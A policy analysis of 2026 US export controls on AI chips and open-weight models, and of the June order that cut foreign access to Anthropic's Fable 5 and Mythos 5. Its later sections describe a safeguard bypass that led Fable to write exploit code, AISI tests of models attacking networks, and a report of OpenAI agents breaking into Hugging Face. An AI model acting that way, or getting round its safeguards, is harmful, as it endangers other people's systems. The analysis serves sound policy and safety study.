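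BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a Chinese company would use more than half of the centre's computing. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS told companies that had breached the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice about computing services have reason to object.

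### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a durable gap and may have pushed China into building cheaper models and giving them away. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that developers like the models, but a cheap model can be popular without equalling the best one. They also don't measure how large the gap would have been without the controls.

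Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones in ability by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag may be short partly because Chinese developers train on American models' answers, which chip controls do not prevent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for training.

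DeepSeek, one of the three companies Anthropic accused, is the usual example of training on a small budget. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, at an estimated cost of about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. Nvidia was allowed to sell H800s to China until BIS tightened the rule in 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the weakness of the first rule than about the strength of the later ones.

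Statements by Chinese developers are the best evidence that the controls have hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from China's Huawei, run into technical failures and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. That December, in its report on V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because the company had used less computing to train it. Developers have some interest in blaming the controls, but DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in its own product.

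Smuggling reduces the controls' effect by an unknown amount. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have reached China. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips, however, when renting was apparently legal.

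The Chinese government, as well as US controls, has contributed to Chinese developers' shortage of computing power. After Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser infer that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. Beijing may instead have accepted weaker models for a while to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

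This evidence suggests that the controls made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies but left them only months behind. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair the flaws that a new model can find. By comparison, the encryption controls seem to have slowed routine use abroad for about a decade.

### Falling computing needs

A limit on computing power restricts an ability only while that ability requires more computing than the limit allows. Training DeepSeek-V3 already requires less than the November 2026 threshold. V3 was trained on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so a company could repeat the training run on 757 rented H100s in about five months. V3 was close to the frontier when it appeared, less than two years before the rule took effect.

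Better designs, data and training techniques keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

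Later estimates vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examined the cost of running models of a given quality and attributed a threefold annual improvement to algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. In December 2025 Aaron Scher argued in an online essay that the figure might be about 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, where a developer matches a score that an earlier frontier model reached. Catching up can be much easier than reaching the score first, partly because the newcomer can train on the stronger model's answers.

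These rates have very different consequences for a hardware limit. Suppose an ability takes *N* chips to train today, and the number falls by a factor of *g* every year. It reaches a limit of *n* chips after

*t* = ln(*N* / *n*) / ln *g*

years. For an ability that takes 100,000 H100s today and a limit of 750, the wait is about four and a half years if *g* is 3, and about 14 months if *g* is 60. The formula assumes that the training run lasts as long as before and that the developer knows the improved methods.

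Both rates are consistent with computing still mattering to the leading developers. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training computing explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Away from the frontier, better techniques greatly reduced the computing a developer needed to reach a fixed level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another study by Gundlach's group, found that most of the past gains depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed.

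Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular ability out of reach. More efficient training methods don't necessarily stop the controls from keeping Chinese developers behind American ones, because the companies with the most chips can use those methods too. But the controls can only delay a hostile group that wants to train a model that can, for example, write working attacks on computer systems. AI laws that set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training have a related problem, since later models can reach the same ability while staying below the threshold.

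Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A server with eight H200s has enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3 and counts for about 1% of the 12 million TPP threshold. Someone who wants to serve millions of customers, or run thousands of AI agents at once, needs many more chips, but a criminal group with a copy of the weights may need only one such server. The November rule's stated purpose, in the text Johnson quotes, is to hinder companies in countries of concern from using US chips to train advanced models. It was not designed to stop a small group from running a model that already exists.

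### Other uses of the same chips

AI chips are general-purpose computing equipment. A data centre can use them to forecast the weather, screen possible drugs or choose which videos to show people, and their TPP is the same for every use. The November rule makes one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", meaning tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, though the supplier still has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception would let a Chinese online shop rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to recommend shoes without the data centre's supplier needing a licence under the new data-centre control, but it would not cover a Chinese drug company renting the same chips for research.

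BIS considers licence applications case by case, so it could grant the drug company's supplier a licence. Officials would then have to judge the customer's intentions and check whether it kept to them, as they tried to with exported computers in the 1990s. That may be harder with rented chips, because a customer can switch from drug research to training a language model without moving any equipment.

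## Openly released model weights

Export controls on chips affect who can train a frontier model, but they come too late once somebody has trained one and posted the weights on the internet. From then on, the closest precedent is the encryption program PGP. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Foreign developers can also publish weights, whatever US law requires. By 2026, Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were the main suppliers of open-weight models.

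Honest users also benefit from open release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the advantages. People can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer. They can adapt it to a particular job, and they need not worry that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

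*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get the model, they can alter it more freely and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't withdraw it or see how it is used. All five were equally true of the encryption program PGP, so openness alone doesn't make AI a different kind of problem.

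Openly released weights may differ from encryption software such as PGP in what they can do for the person who has them. A smuggler could use PGP to hide his messages, but not to learn how to smuggle. A model can explain a technique, write code and correct its user's mistakes, so it may supply a skill that the user lacks. Developers also build safeguards into models, which PGP did not have, but someone who holds the weights can remove or bypass them.

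### The marginal-risk framework

How much skill a model really adds is an empirical question. By early 2024 many people had warned that open models could help terrorists or hackers, and many others had replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were often talking about different things. They proposed that anyone who claims that open models increase a particular risk should work through six steps:

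1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk after allowing for those defences. The comparison may be with web search, with a closed model or with some other baseline, but the analyst has to say which.
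5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though this didn't make them wrong. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. But the six steps don't favour either side, and the paper's two worked examples produced different results.

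The first example was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low. The second was fake sexual images of real people. Open image models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone and made these images much easier to produce than photo-editing software had. There were already victims, and the marginal risk was considerable. It was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but websites could still remove the images and the versions of the models adapted to make them.

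Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of. The choice of baseline in step 4 can also obscure how risk accumulates across releases. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that the model would add at most a little biological risk, because another open-weight model already performed about as well. That comparison is fair for one release, but every developer can make it in turn. If ten successive releases each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), even though no single increase looks important.

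### The 2024 NTIA report and what has changed

The US government adopted much the same reasoning in July 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency examined the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI.

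NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options. The government could restrict the release of weights, promote openness, or monitor the risks and prepare to act on them. NTIA chose monitoring. It advised against restrictions "at this time" and wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on the results, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult". NTIA found too little evidence to justify a restriction in 2024, but it did not find that open weights were safe.

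Some of the evidence has since changed, most clearly on software flaws. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Although this was a research demonstration, it weakens the 2024 judgment that open models added little to this risk.

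The government has also built some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and judged it probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to release the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* likewise found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

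The White House has been less consistent. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. In August, the administration showed AI companies its plan for these reviews, which reportedly exempted American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of the American coverage, adds that the plan covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Developers submit these models voluntarily.

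The exemption makes some sense if open models are well behind, and Xinhua reports that the government might review them later if their abilities jump. But reviewing a model before release matters most for open weights, because the developer of a hosted model can still add safeguards or withdraw it after release.

### Evidence from biology

Biology is a good test of the framework because researchers have run a large controlled experiment on it. The threat is a person with almost no laboratory experience who wants to make a dangerous virus. Papers and instructional videos are already online, so the sensible baseline is a novice with internet access but no AI. Many DNA suppliers already screen orders, and the difficulty of laboratory work is another obstacle.

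Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work when they already had the internet. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and worked alone on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

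The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

RR = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79.

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. There were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering participants or more than doubling their success rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

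The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, far more than did. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Partial results favoured AI somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

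The models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, and novices could not always tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends on handling cells and equipment. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to use the models well, and that more experienced users might do better.

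Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying out a whole project. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. However, they ran the models without safety classifiers, so the help participants received was closer to what an open-weight model would give than to what the public gets from a hosted one.

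Developers' own assessments sound more worrying. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in summer 2025 that their models frequently exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' safety tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

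These assessments are compatible with the trial because they concern different people and different models. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, which the novices in Boston often could not do. On the present evidence, mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most, and the marginal risk from trained teams using stronger models is still uncertain. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing whether the customer consulted an open model, a closed one or a textbook, which helps with the fifth step of the framework.

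### How far open models trail closed ones

Open release matters more if open models are nearly as good as closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a leading open-weight model and finding the first closed model that performed equally well. The lag is the time between the two releases.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the Boston trial. If the index is a fair guide to ability in biology, anyone with suitable hardware could by then download and run a model about as helpful as those the novices had used.

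AISI measured how far two Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed models on cyber tasks. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, consisting of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier at release, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

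The July 2026 figures in the table are AISI's, and the rest are estimates from *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

| Published | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
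| September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber lag could grow again. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. If no open-weight model equals Mythos Preview before December 2026, the lag will be at least eight months. Open models are often cheap, though. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

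### Rules that cover only hosted models

Suppose a law required every provider of hosted models to refuse a certain kind of hacking request unless the customer was a vetted defender. If open-weight models lagged hosted ones by six months, a criminal could wait that long, run an open-weight model on private hardware and make the same request without any provider seeing it. The law would have delayed the misuse by about six months.

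AISI calls this delay "preparation time" and treats it as a reason to act quickly. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A browser company that can find and fix its flaws in a few weeks would gain a lot from six months, while a hospital that relies on old equipment might gain very little. The delay is also shorter than most legislatures take to pass a law, so a rule written for one year's dangerous models would take effect for hosted models just as their open equivalents appeared.

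A rule on hosting would still affect many users of open-weight models, because they don't run the models themselves. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese open models, all through approved American providers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialised hosting companies know which models they are running, and that developers could work with them on monitoring. These companies would have to comply if lawmakers placed the duty on any company that runs a model for customers, and not only on the model's developer. The rule would not cover people who run a model on hardware they control.

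Hosted providers may also be able to lengthen the lag by preventing distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's answers. They are well placed to notice when somebody collects answers in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If he is right, better security at hosted providers would have slowed the open model's development, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

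### The 2026 dispute over open release

Kratsios's accusation set off a wider argument about whether governments should restrict open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounted to theft. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought Washington would almost certainly put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Washington had not done so by November, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials were instead discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

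People who favour restrictions worry most that nobody can undo a release. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, answers that open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-safety organisation, considers this argument overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both claims are plausible, since Hugging Face has security staff of a kind most hospitals lack.

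In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) makes a fuller case against restrictions. He argues that export controls work best on bulky equipment that officials can trace, whereas weights are already all over the world. An Entity List designation would not stop an American from downloading a Chinese company's file, and a ban on a free file would conflict with the legal protection for informational materials. He would prefer that hosted providers guard against distillation and misuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. His opponents can reply that this would not stop a criminal who already has the weights.

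Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees with Stout that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right places.

The dispute is also about money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that free models discourage investment in frontier ones. Stout replies that Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what Windows did and became the basis of a large industry. He adds that a ban would protect a few American companies from competition. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so it would benefit from the policy Ball's argument supports, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

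A common objection to American restrictions on open weights is that other countries would not follow them. Just Security published an essay in 2026 arguing that ending open-weight development in the United States would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The objection is strong as long as Chinese companies can publish their models freely, but Beijing may not always let them.

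In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thresholds for models include 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion weights and a place among the world's ten best on relevant rankings. Hosted access and weights that are already public would be exempt. A ministry spokesperson promised that open-source releases would get clearance as soon as a company filed for it. If so, the rule may amount to little more than registration.

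Several proposals fall between a ban and no rules at all. A piece in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. An earlier essay, published in Just Security in 2025, recommended judging releases model by model, partly because export controls do little about misuse at home. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving companies antitrust protection so they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

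An evaluation before publication takes place while the developer still has full control of the weights. It would work for American companies that accepted the trade, but a foreign developer could ignore it, and evaluators would have to anticipate abilities that users might discover only after release.

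## The 2026 order to cut off foreign access to two AI models

A developer can withdraw a model after release if it has kept the model's weights to itself. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government order. Officials feared that people abroad would use the models to break into computers. The order was the first export control on access to an AI model, but governments had been trying to write export rules for hacking software since 2013.

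### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each country controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the members added products for making and running "intrusion software". Researchers had found European companies, among them Gamma Group and Hacking Team, selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

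The definition of intrusion software had two parts. The software must be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to make it carry out outside instructions. Most exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in other software, divert programs in this way. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller with an infected laptop might then have been an exporter.

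In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. It received almost 300 comments, many from security researchers who objected that the rule would hinder defenders. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. She would normally send the company code that proves the flaw is real and explain how it works. Under the proposal, that could count as information for developing intrusion software, so she might need a licence to warn the manufacturer. Google predicted that it would have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Under the deemed-export rule, a security team might also need permission to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office.

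BIS never adopted the proposal. The United States asked the other members for changes, with Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, among its negotiators. In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Most exports to most countries now qualify for a licence exception. Exporters still need a licence for many sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia, and for any sale where they have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

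The United States therefore took eight years to arrive at a rule that depends mostly on who receives a tool and why. An earlier rule based on what the code does had covered both attackers and defenders. There is little evidence that the controls did much against spyware at first. Hacking Team obtained a broad export licence from the Italian government and kept it until 2016, so the control had no effect in that case until officials were willing to refuse.

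### A control on model weights that BIS never enforced

The US introduced its first export control written for AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and that BIS would normally have refused licences for exports to all but a group of favoured countries.

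For a language model, a common approximation of the computing used in training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights that work on each word or part of a word, and *D* is the number of words and parts of words in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion words and parts of words, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS itself did not think any existing model met it, though it expected some to do so soon.

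Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computing than the largest published model. The threshold was in effect the larger of 10^26 and the computing used to train that published model. A Chinese company could therefore have freed American companies' weights from control by publishing a big enough model. Exempting the closed models made some sense, because there is little point in restricting weights when people can download comparable ones. But computing is a rough measure of ability, and a large published model might have been much worse at hacking than the closed models exempted because of it.

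BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply. Shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until the November 2026 rule on chips, in which it stated that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

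### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece opposing the later shutdown, notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He demanded that the company apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (News Times, 2026, republishing a Bloomberg report). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable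 way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

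Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach people who should not have it. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it went only to organisations the government had approved, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

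Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases future ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic thus regained its product partly by accepting duties that no statute or published rule had imposed.

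### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's version of events, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official who likewise said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement on the evening of the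 order.

Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

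Anthropic called the bypass narrow from the start. It objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no company could release a frontier model if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic gave more detail at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write code demonstrating the same exploit. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

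This is a test of marginal risk, and if the results are right, the bypass gave users almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the test itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so Amazon or CAISI could check the claim. The government has published no evaluation to compare with it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's reliance on CAISI unless the government had other evidence.

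The government's caution has a better argument behind it than the one Sacks made. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full abilities. Researchers got past part of those safeguards within three days of release. Officials could reasonably worry that somebody would soon find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and might prefer to stop the product before that happened. Anthropic itself expects people to find such jailbreaks eventually. But the same reasoning applies to any capable model whose safety depends on its safeguards, and no similar order from Commerce to Anthropic's rivals has become public.

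The company repaired the flaw in less than three weeks by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two measures. A government could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, though letting the companies score their own products would be unwise.

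Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order, according to CyberScoop, which also reports that Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". In August a federal judge struck down the supply-chain designation and rejected the "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling concerned a different department's decision, so it does not prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released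 GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of partners the government had approved, which also counts somewhat against a political motive.

### What the AISI tests showed

Stronger evidence than the Amazon report supported the fear that such models could help attackers. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. The first test was a set of exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the exercises AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

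AISI's second test was the 32-step network attack that it later used to test open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts soon afterwards.

Ten attempts each are too few to tell which of the two leading models was better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI warned that the test did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. The result suggests that these models could take over a small, poorly protected network once they had a way in, but a bank with a competent security team is a much harder target.

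These results give the government good reason to care who uses an unrestricted Mythos. They are weaker support for singling out Anthropic, because GPT-5.5 did about as well and remained available throughout June. They also measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold, and the dispute over Fable was only about its safeguards.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order had to meet three legal requirements, and each caused difficulty. Commerce needed the power to impose it, the order had to concern an item that the export rules cover, and the transaction had to count as exporting that item.

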